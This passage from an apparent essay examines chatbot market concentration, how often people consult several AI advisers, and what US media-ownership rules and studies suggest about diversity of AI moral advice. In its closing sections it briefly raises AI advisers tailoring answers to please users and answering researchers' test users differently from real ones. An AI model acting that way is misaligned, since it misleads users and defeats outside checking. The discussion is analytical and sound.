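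Many people won't ask for a second opinion. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, 336 people judged film reviews again, and those outside the control group could click a button to see another person's judgment. Only 34% to 39% clicked it even once in 20 reviews. The 31 people who clicked it and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 61% for similar people without the button. They showed no clear increase in rejecting its correct answers. This is the most encouraging result in the three experiments, but it comes from a small group who chose to ask.

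## Who owns the advisers and how many people consult more than one

The people in Lu and colleagues' experiment could get a second opinion by clicking a button, and most never did. Getting one in ordinary life takes more effort, because people have to open another company's chatbot and explain the problem again. How many people do this and how many separate companies are available depend on the market for advisers, and published estimates of that market differ widely.

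### Why ChatGPT's share can be 46% or 81%

The analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4% of the world market at the end of May 2026, Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). For September, the marketing agency Graphite put ChatGPT above 81% and every rival below 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The estimates differ mainly because the two firms counted different things.

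Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) describes its measure as unique users across app and website, so someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop counts once. But someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini seems to count twice, once for each. Tech Newsday gives ChatGPT 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Dividing each chatbot's user count by its share gives about 2.4 billion every time, which appears to be the sum of all the chatbots' audiences. On this measure, ChatGPT's share falls whenever one of its users tries a rival, even if that person keeps using ChatGPT.

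Graphite counts sessions, so a person who opens a chatbot ten times a day counts for more than one who opens it once a week. ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September. Dividing the September sessions by Sensor Tower's user counts from May gives about 56 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user and fewer than 12 for each Gemini user.

Session counts may exaggerate the gap, though. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* explains that a website visit ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, while app sessions follow actual use. Repeatedly returning to an app could therefore add more sessions than repeatedly returning to a website. Time spent gives a figure in between. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports about 215 minutes a month per ChatGPT user, 100 per Gemini user and 120 per Claude user. Multiplying these by the number of users of each gives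 ChatGPT roughly 71% of the time people spend on the three.

ChatGPT's share is smaller when apps are left out. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts it at about 53% of visits to AI websites in May 2026. Graphite's 81% also comes from Similarweb data, so most of the difference must come from apps, which by Graphite's earlier estimate account for 83% of use. Graphite found that Similarweb's web figures matched several sites' own records well, but it had no way to check the app figures. ChatGPT's large lead depends mainly on those app figures, which no outsider has checked.

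For moral advice, the best measure is probably which chatbot people say they mainly use. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

### How concentrated the market is

Economists summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

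index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The squares of the three largest shares in Sensor Tower's data are 2,153, 767 and 106, which add up to about 3,030. Tech Digest (2026) reports that the other assistants each have less than 5%, so together they add at most about 75. The largest share in Graphite's data, 81%, contributes 6,561, and the five smaller chatbots bring the total to between about 6,630 and 6,740.

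The table adds three measures, including one of daily app users from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The figures in the last column are minimums because some small shares are unpublished.

| What the measure counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily app users, US, April 2026 | 38.1% | about 25% | 2,200 |
| Monthly users, worldwide, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 3,000 |
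| Website visits, worldwide, May 2026 | about 53% | 27–28% | 3,500 |
| Main assistant, US AI users, June 2026 | 58.2% | 25.4% | 4,100 |
| Web and app sessions, worldwide, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | 6,600 |

Every figure is above 1,800, the level at which US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated. The 2023 merger guidelines lowered this threshold from 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). After the change of government in 2025, the new chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that the guidelines remained in effect. Brown (2026) reports in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* that an FTC lawyer said in January 2026 that the agency was relying on them for AI deals. The threshold matters when companies want to merge and the merger would raise the index further, but crossing it doesn't make a company's existing share unlawful.

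Divided by 10,000, the index is also the chance that two randomly chosen units of use went to the same company, a measure more relevant to the worry about monoculture than to merger law. For two random sessions in Graphite's data, that chance is about two in three. If the woman and her mother are like two random Americans in Zou's survey, the chance that they share a main assistant is about 41%.

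However, the index doesn't measure whether anyone gets a second opinion. A market scores 1,000 if ten equal groups of people each use a different chatbot, but also if everyone divides their time equally among all ten. The safeguard works only in the second case, and only if people put the same questions to more than one chatbot.

### How many people use more than one

Economists call it multi-homing when someone uses more than one provider for the same purpose. Estimates of how common it is depend on how much use counts:

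| Who and when | What counts as using two or more | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged users, late 2025 | Used both in the past six months | 82% |
| US AI users, June 2026 | Have tried a second assistant | about 80% |
| The same people | Rely on different assistants for different tasks | about 43% |
| US app users, early 2026 | Opened both apps at least once | about 20% |
| US app users, spring 2026 | Opened both apps at least five times in a month | 14% |

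The first row comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), which recruited mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Four fifths of its respondents used AI every day, so they are a poor guide to everyone else. The next two rows come from Zou, who weighted an online panel to resemble American AI users by age and education. The app figures come from Apptopia (2026) and its later brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), which record the apps people opened rather than the ones they remember using.

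Estimates of how many chatbots people use differ mostly because some count the chatbots people have tried and others count the ones they rely on. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots, and the shares add up to 116%. About half of adults use chatbots at all (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the average user has used a little over two. Paid respondents in Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026) had regularly used 4.2 chatbots on average, but the median respondent used only one daily.

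The share of people who regularly use two chatbots and could easily put a moral question to both is probably between 14% and 43%. The 14% is probably too low because Apptopia tracks only apps, so someone with ChatGPT on her phone and Claude in her browser counts as having one chatbot. Zou's 43% may be too high because it includes people who write code with one assistant and do everything else with another.

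People who consult more than one AI adviser are also mostly not the ones who most need the safeguard. In autumn 2025, 82.2% of visitors to ChatGPT's website used no other AI site, compared with 49.1% of Gemini's and 18% of Claude's, according to Similarweb figures in TechRadar's *Google Gemini just saw a 46% spike in traffic* (2025). These figures exclude apps, just as Apptopia's exclude websites. Steering by ChatGPT would reach far more people than steering by Claude, and most of them would have no other AI adviser that might expose it, whereas most Claude users would.

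Apptopia finds it unsurprising that so many people stick to one app, because the models are very similar and rivals quickly copy each other's improvements. If that is right, the similarity between models makes a second adviser less useful and also gives people less reason to look for one.

### The same question or different tasks

Using several chatbots protects moral deliberation only if people compare the chatbots' answers. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) argues that consumers switch chatbots by task, but its figures suggest that many also use more than one for the same kind of task. For learning and self-improvement, 70% of respondents used ChatGPT and 60% used Gemini, so at least 30% used both. For shopping, the figures were 60% and 57%, so at least 17% used both. These people may not be comparing answers, though, since someone can learn Spanish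 with one chatbot and statistics with the other.

For *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people in their twenties, all of whom already used at least two models, to keep a diary of their AI use for four days, and then interviewed them. All ten had a main model and turned to others for particular jobs, such as polishing text that the main model had drafted. Four cross-checked answers when they needed reliable information.

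One participant pasted Claude's answer into ChatGPT and asked for comment, hoping to start a debate between the two. Another took ChatGPT's answer to Gemini for supporting evidence, then took the evidence back to ChatGPT. Checking this way can catch invented facts, but the second model starts from the first one's framing of the problem. If ChatGPT never mentioned what the woman promised her mother and she pasted its reply into Gemini, Gemini would be likely to leave the promise out too. She would do better to ask Gemini the original question before showing it ChatGPT's reply.

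Participants checked answers to personal questions less than answers to work questions. Three kept one model for personal matters and another for work, and they mostly brought in extra models for work. Another never used her main model for personal counselling because she said she thought it would be a waste of time. With only ten participants, six of them graduate students, the diaries can't establish how common any of this is. But they are the closest evidence available, because none of the larger surveys seems to have measured how often people put the same moral question to two chatbots.

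Privacy gives people a reason not to consult several advisers. To consult five companies about her brother, the woman has to tell all five about his addiction. In Zou's survey, the main reason people gave for not using AI for personal advice was concern about their data. In a choice experiment, respondents valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month on average and $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. These payments were hypothetical, and only 18% of respondents had ever paid for better privacy, but the pattern still counts against the safeguard, because people are most reluctant to share the problems on which they might most want a second opinion.

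### Whether rivals can break in

Market shares can change quickly. According to Apptopia figures reported by Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. The concentration index calculated from those three shares fell from about 5,000 to about 2,900. Claude's share of daily US app users then rose from 1.5% in January 2026 to 13.1% in April. Graphite's figures also show a decline for ChatGPT, from 89% of sessions in late 2025 to 81%, though only the newer total includes DeepSeek.

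Part of Claude's rise followed a dispute about ethics. Huang reports that after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, ChatGPT uninstalls rose to about 200% above the app's average in one week of March. Many of those users appeared to switch to Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, had declined a partnership with the Pentagon. So some users do leave a provider over conduct they think is wrong. They could react to this deal because it was in the news, but steering inside private conversations would be much harder to notice.

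People who download a second chatbot often keep using the first. Apptopia compared how long people spent in their usual chatbot in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival. In three of the four pairings it examined, people kept using the new app and spent more time in the old one. The exception was the pairing in which ChatGPT users downloaded Claude, after which they spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. Competition is a better safeguard against steering when people keep both chatbots than when they switch.

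Defaults work against newcomers that don't own a phone system or a search engine. PYMNTS found that 73% of people who used dedicated AI platforms on Android phones used Gemini, compared with 49% on iPhones. Google makes both Gemini and Android. The two groups of phone owners differ in other ways, but PYMNTS attributes the gap mainly to default placement. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* likewise says Google's push on Android, including notifications that lead searchers into Gemini chats, probably drove Gemini's growth. This kind of competition moves users from ChatGPT to one of the few companies big enough to set defaults.

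A model's memory also discourages people from switching. Four of the ten diarists sometimes stayed with a familiar model because it already had information about them. One, a wildlife photographer, said that Gemini knew he was crazy about birds but "Claude would just think I'm a weirdo." Awan and colleagues concluded that switching costs are negligible, but they surveyed enthusiasts. Switching does have one advantage, since a new adviser hasn't spent months learning what the user likes to hear.

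Trust is another obstacle. Among Americans who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou can't tell whether using Claude builds trust or trusting it leads people to try it. Fewer than half of the respondents had heard of DeepSeek.

Yet DeepSeek may be the best evidence that new companies can enter the market. In early 2026 it was one of three chatbots that together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps worldwide, according to Sensor Tower. Anyone can also download its models, so a church or charity could build its own adviser on one without paying to train a leading model, which few organisations could afford. That adviser would have a separate owner but might keep the base model's leanings.

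### How many companies stand behind the brands

Counting brands overstates the number of advisers. Microsoft built Copilot mainly on OpenAI's models and began adding Anthropic's in September 2025. Perplexity lets subscribers choose among several companies' models. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models, including those behind Siri, on Gemini. Someone who asks ChatGPT and then Copilot may therefore get both answers from OpenAI's models. Counting Copilot's users in Zou's survey as OpenAI's raises the concentration index from about 4,100 to 4,580.

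The model developers also have financial ties to one another. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, so Google, which makes Gemini, profits if Claude does well. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing. These ties link the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which together have 84% of the market Sensor Tower measures.

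A January 2025 FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Staff found that the investors had rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that the deals could make it costly for developers to change suppliers and could give investors sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. Two commissioners dissented in part, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became FTC chairman days later.

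Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had similar worries but did not block the deals. In April 2024 it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It later decided it had no power to investigate Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic as a merger. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's policy had not grown into control of the company.

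Neither authority was investigating moral advice. The theory of competing advisers depends on providers gaining when they expose one another, and an investor with money in two of them gains less from a scandal at either. This is a weak reason for concern, because owning shares in a company is very different from deciding what moral advice its chatbot gives, and neither authority's findings suggest that any investor has tried to do that.

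Direct agreements between providers would be a more obvious threat. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The claim concerns the pace of development, not the content of chatbots' answers, and public support does not prove an agreement.

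The law on such cooperation is unusually unclear. US authorities withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the FTC and the Justice Department were still asking for views on a replacement in 2026. Some cooperation on safety could benefit users. But if providers agreed on a common way to handle sensitive questions, a user who asked them all about assisted dying could get the same cautious reply that avoids the question, even if no provider meant to steer her.

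## Whether diverse media owners produced diverse viewpoints

If a few companies come to control all the popular AI advisers, governments could limit each company's market share. The United States has limited television ownership since 1941, partly on the theory that having many owners produces many views. This is the longest-running real-world test of that theory.

### Limits on who may own what

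The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, at first limited each owner to three television stations nationwide. It later raised the limit to five, then seven, then twelve. In 1985 it also capped the share of the country's television households that one company's stations could reach at 25%. Congress had the FCC raise this cap to 35% in 1996. The FCC raised it to 45% in 2003, and Congress lowered it to 39% a year later.

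Reach counts the households in a station's area, whether or not they watch it. The FCC also counted only half the households for stations on UHF channels, which once had weaker signals. A company with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of the country and still comply, even after digital broadcasting had removed the weakness.

Other US rules apply locally. One company may own at most two television stations in a local market. For decades, nobody could own both a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same place, but the FCC repealed that ban in 2017, and the Supreme Court upheld the repeal in 2021.

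The European Union has taken a less numerical approach. Under its Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, member states must assess media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism or editorial independence. This assessment is separate from the ordinary competition review and must cover how the merger would affect public opinion, what protects the editors from the owner, and whether the companies could survive without merging. The law is too new for there to be much evidence of its effect on the diversity of viewpoints.

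### The repeal of the national cap

On August 6, 2026, the FCC (2026) voted two to one to repeal the 39% cap and judge large television mergers case by case. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft order published three weeks earlier, sets out the reasoning. By its account, viewpoint diversity depends on the choice of stations in each viewer's own area. A company that buys a station in a new city replaces one owner with another, so viewers there have as many voices as before.

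Suppose each of 100 cities has four stations, and all 400 stations have different owners. If one company buys a station in every city, each city still has four owners, but the country now has 301 instead of 400, and one of them can address every city at once. The FCC's argument is correct about each city but doesn't account for this national change.

The draft also defines viewpoint diversity as the availability of content reflecting a variety of perspectives, but it measures this by counting local voices and says the mix of views among them doesn't matter. That assumes the link between owners and content that is in question.

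The majority added that viewers now have far more alternatives, including streaming services, podcasts and about 200 million active websites. It also expects larger companies to attract more investment and spend more on local programmes. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC's chairman says the old ban on joint ownership helped ruin local newspapers, nearly 3,500 of which have closed.

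Commissioner Anna Gomez, who voted against the repeal, drew the opposite conclusion from the same industry. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026), she points out that the largest newspaper chains grew from a third of the industry to 70% while more than 3,300 papers disappeared. Neither set of figures shows what caused the closures. The ban blocked only buyers who already owned a broadcast station nearby, and Carr himself lists Craigslist and social media among the papers' troubles. The chains may have bought papers because they were already failing.

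Gomez's main objection is that Congress fixed the cap at 39% and only Congress can change it. The majority says Congress merely told the FCC to amend its own rule. The courts will have to decide. In late November, a coalition of unions and nonprofits asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to suspend the repeal (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Cable and other pay-television groups filed similar challenges in Washington (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*). The FCC has scheduled a vote on radio ownership limits for December 17.

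In March, before the repeal, the FCC waived the cap so that Nexstar, a large owner of local stations, could buy its rival Tegna for $6.2 billion. Several states and the satellite company DirecTV sued under antitrust law, and in April a federal judge ordered Nexstar to keep the two businesses separate. He wrote that combining them would "eliminate competition and result in newsroom layoffs and shutdowns" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). In August he found that Nexstar had broken the order by making board appointments (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*).

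In its brief, Nexstar asks the court to narrow the order because it says the merger could reduce competition only in the 31 local markets where both companies owned major network stations (TheWrap, *Nexstar Urges Appeals Court to Narrow Nationwide TEGNA Merger Injunction*). Nexstar is applying the FCC's local reasoning to prices instead of viewpoints. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 17, and the trial is due to begin in July 2027, according to Law360. Even if the states win, they will have shown that the merger harms competition, not that it narrows the range of opinion.

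### Why rivals can end up alike

Peter Steiner argued in 1952, writing about radio, that separate owners might offer less variety than a single owner. Suppose 80 out of 100 television viewers will watch only a mainstream programme and the other 20 will watch only something different. Three stations have separate owners who each want the largest audience. If all three show mainstream programmes and split that audience evenly, each gets about 27 viewers. A station that switched would get only 20, so none does. A single owner of all three stations would show the different programme on one of them, because that would bring the total audience from 80 to 100.

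If all three show the mainstream programme, each gets about 27 viewers. A station that switched to the minority programme would get only 20, so none of them switches, and 20 people have nothing to watch. A company that owned all three stations would gain nothing by having them compete for the same 80 people, so it would put the minority programme on one of them and attract all 100 viewers.

Adding enough owners also solves the problem. If five separate stations all showed the mainstream programme, each would get 16 viewers, so one would do better by serving the 20 minority viewers. The single owner's variety depends on those 20 people refusing to watch the mainstream programme. If they would watch it when nothing else was on, the company could save money by showing it on every station.

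The owner in Steiner's model cares only about audience size. An owner who wants to persuade people has the opposite incentive, because a station that argues against the owner's politics defeats the purpose of buying it. So whether a single owner makes its outlets different or similar depends a good deal on what the owner wants.

*Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2012) found that competition increased the variety of views among US newspapers in the early twentieth century, when many openly supported a party. Papers tended to match their readers' politics, but they also tried to differ from local competitors. A town with a Republican majority could still support a Democratic paper if a Republican one already had most of the Republican readers.

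### What happened when newspapers changed hands

A direct test compares outlets' viewpoints before and after a change of owner, but viewpoints are hard to measure. In *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation* (2009), Ho and Quinn measured them by treating newspapers as extra members of the Supreme Court. They collected more than 1,600 editorial positions that 25 leading newspapers took on the Court's decisions between 1988 and 2004, and recorded whether each paper agreed with the majority or the dissent.

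A statistical model then placed newspapers and justices on one scale from liberal to conservative. A paper that regularly sided with the conservative justices in split decisions ended up near them. The New York Post, for example, came closest to Antonin Scalia, one of the Court's most conservative members. Because the model tracked papers over time, Ho and Quinn could see whether the papers moved closer together after a merger or sale.

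The five mergers and acquisitions in Ho and Quinn's data had no common effect. In a summary published by Stanford Law School, they report that a paper's views stayed stable after a chain bought it, as with Hearst's purchase of the San Francisco Chronicle. After the New York Times bought the Boston Globe, the two papers swapped places on the scale. Convergence was clearest in Atlanta, where the Journal and the Constitution merged their editorial boards in 2001 and the combined paper's position fell between those of its predecessors.

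In Atlanta, the two boards had disagreed sharply before they merged. In 1999 the Constitution praised a ruling that schools could be liable for some misconduct by students, while the Journal complained that it would bring a flood of lawsuits. The merged board had so much trouble agreeing that around 2006 the paper gave up unsigned editorials. It ran signed columns instead, which again split into liberal and conservative camps, so readers who had once seen one side now had both in the same paper.

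Atlanta also isn't really a case of ownership change, because Cox had owned both papers since 1950. For half a century it published two editorial pages with opposing views, much as Steiner's theory would allow. The pages converged only when Cox merged their editorial boards. This history fits Ho and Quinn's conclusion that editorial policies matter as much as ownership.

But five cases are too few to establish a general rule. Editorials about the Supreme Court are also a small part of a newspaper, and the measure doesn't cover news reporting, where an owner might have more influence over which stories appear. A single left-right scale also can't represent an argument that belongs to neither side.

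### Readers, owners and one determined buyer

In another well-known study, published in 2010, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured the slant of news reporting in more than 400 US daily newspapers by its vocabulary. Republicans in Congress were more likely to say "death tax" and Democrats "estate tax", so they counted a paper that favoured the Republicans' phrases as leaning right. They then asked whether a paper's slant followed its readers' politics or its owner's identity.

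Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant, and ownership for far less. When two papers had the same owner but served cities with different politics, each paper's slant mostly matched its city's. This is evidence against the idea that owners routinely impose their politics, but readers' preferences and ownership together left most of the variation unexplained, and some of that was probably measurement error.

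Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain (2019) later found that a new owner clearly changed stations' coverage. They examined transcripts from 743 local television stations during 2017, the year Sinclair, a company with conservative politics, bought a group of stations. They compared changes at those stations with changes at others in the same markets. The purchased stations increased their national political coverage by about a quarter, largely by reducing coverage of local politics, and their slant moved to the right.

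Since neighbouring stations served the same viewers, a change in local taste can't easily explain the difference. The purchased stations also lost a few viewers, which would be unlikely if the owner were only giving people what they wanted. Sharing national segments is cheaper than reporting on dozens of city councils, so cost may explain the loss of local coverage, but it explains the move to the right less well.

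The newspaper and television results are compatible. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how much owners mattered across the industry, and most owners wanted to sell papers. Martin and McCrain studied the few months after a purchase by one buyer with a known political outlook. An ownership rule that has little effect in an average year could still matter when such a buyer tries to acquire an outlet.

Gomez also cites a study by Danilo Yanich and Benjamin Bagozzi (2025) of stations linked by common ownership or a service agreement. When one station in a pair produced the news and the other reused it, at least half of the text in their transcripts matched exactly. This is strong evidence that two channels can offer little more than one. But many such pairs operate in the same city, so the finding supports the local ownership limit more directly than the national cap.

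### Baker's objection to counting viewpoints

The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, in *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Ownership* (2009), called Ho and Quinn's findings "entirely irrelevant" to the proper debate about ownership. In his book *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2007), he had argued that a democracy should spread power over public opinion as widely as it can, for much the same reason that it spreads votes. By this reasoning, agreement among owners doesn't justify concentrating ownership, just as agreement among voters doesn't justify cancelling half their votes. 400 independent owners who agree are safer than one owner who publishes 400 opinions, because the single owner could withdraw any of them at any time.

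Part of Baker's argument is a moral claim that no data could refute. Baker's practical claim, that dispersed ownership guards against abuse, can be tested, but Ho and Quinn's data don't test it. Five mergers in ordinary years provide little evidence about how often an owner will abuse its power or whether a safeguard is needed.

A 2006 model by the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat gives Baker some support. In it, a government wants to suppress a damaging story by paying off the press. Suppose the story is worth $1 million to any newspaper that prints it alone. To silence five independent papers, the government must pay each of them $1 million, or $5 million in total, because each knows that the other four will stay quiet. If one company owns all five papers, $1 million is enough. The number of owners matters in this model even if the five papers have always printed identical views.

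A rougher test came in September 2025, when Carr publicly threatened action over a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Nexstar, which needed FCC approval to buy Tegna, then stopped showing his programme on its ABC stations, and Sinclair did the same. Those two decisions took it off dozens of stations. Nexstar denied that the FCC had influenced it, and both companies restored the programme within about ten days, so their power had limits. Still, if dozens of separate owners had held those stations, a government would have had to worry all of them to get the same result.

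Gomez made a similar complaint about the repeal itself, saying it would give more control to companies "whose coverage pleases this administration" (The Star, *US agency ends 39% household cap on local TV station owners*, 2026). A case-by-case review also gives the FCC more discretion over which owners may grow. Carr answers that larger station groups could better stand up to the national networks, which he says already have too much power.

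Baker's argument is strongest against deliberate abuse. Like competition between providers, dispersed ownership does nothing about a blind spot that all the owners share.

### Owners, content and what people actually read

Many disputes about media diversity arise because people use "diversity" to mean different things. In 1999, the communications scholar Philip Napoli distinguished three kinds. Source diversity concerns who owns and produces the media, content diversity concerns what they publish, and exposure diversity concerns what each person reads or watches. Baker cared about sources, and Ho and Quinn measured content. The FCC's list of streaming services and websites doesn't describe either very well, and it provides almost no information about exposure, since someone with 200 million websites to choose from may visit only three.

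The three kinds of diversity can move in different directions. In Atlanta, the number of editorial boards fell, but readers probably saw more opposing opinions than before. A city can also have ten owners with ten outlooks but no exposure diversity, if everyone reads only the paper that agrees with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding that people prefer like-minded news suggests that many readers will do this.

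*Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* proposes judging media power by shares of attention, which better reflects the media people use. Suppose half of a town gets all its news from one channel, and the other half divides its time equally among that channel and four others. The channel reaches everyone, but its share of the town's attention is 60%, the average of 100% and 20%. It has nearly unchecked influence over the first half and much less over the second, so looking at each half separately reveals more than the average does.

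For moral advice, the diversity of views people actually encounter most closely matches what the safeguard requires. Diversity of ownership and content determines what a second adviser could add if someone consulted it.

### What carries over to AI advisers

Some of the media evidence applies fairly directly to AI advisers. Separate owners who seek the same audience may offer it the same thing, so competing chatbots could give similar advice without collusion between their providers or even shared training data. If most people prefer a reassuring answer and the rest will put up with one, every provider has a reason to reassure. A provider might offer sterner advice to win the people who want it, but only if they would switch providers to get it, as the early newspapers did when they catered to readers of the smaller party.

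The Sinclair result also applies to AI, where the danger may be greater. A television company has to buy stations one at a time and work through journalists who can object, resign or leak, whereas an AI provider can change a chatbot's answers for every user at once by retraining it. The Atlanta case suggests a protection, which is to separate the people who decide what an adviser says about contested questions from its owners. The European rules include a test for that kind of separation in newsrooms, but nothing in the media record shows that it would survive an owner determined to end it.

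The legal tools fit less well. A cap on reach makes no sense for chatbots, since any of them can reach everyone with an internet connection. A cap on actual use would catch ChatGPT on most measures of the market, but a merger review wouldn't, because ChatGPT grew by attracting users. The FCC's reasoning about local markets doesn't carry over either, because people in every city choose among the same few chatbots, and one provider's change of policy affects them all. Only the national count, which the FCC set aside, can be used for chatbots.

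The biggest difference between newspapers and AI advisers is privacy. A newspaper prints one edition for a whole city, so its editors have to consider readers who disagree, and anyone can check what it printed. Ho and Quinn could code editorials from decades earlier because everybody had seen the same ones. An AI adviser answers each person separately, and some chatbots already fit their answers on abortion to the user's politics. The same pressure to please readers that led a conservative city's paper to be conservative could therefore lead one AI product to give two neighbours opposite advice.

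Researchers would also find it harder to detect a change like Sinclair's. They can send a chatbot test questions, but an adviser with a long memory may answer an invented user differently from a real one. To see what real users are told, researchers would need them to donate their conversations, and people are least likely to share the most personal ones.

Private answers also weaken the reward for exposing a rival. In Besley and Prat's model, buying newspapers' silence is expensive because a newspaper that breaks it wins the whole audience. A chatbot that tells the woman about the free treatment places gains at most her gratitude. Other people learn that its competitor omitted the places only if she compares the two answers and tells them, or if someone tests the chatbots and publishes the results.
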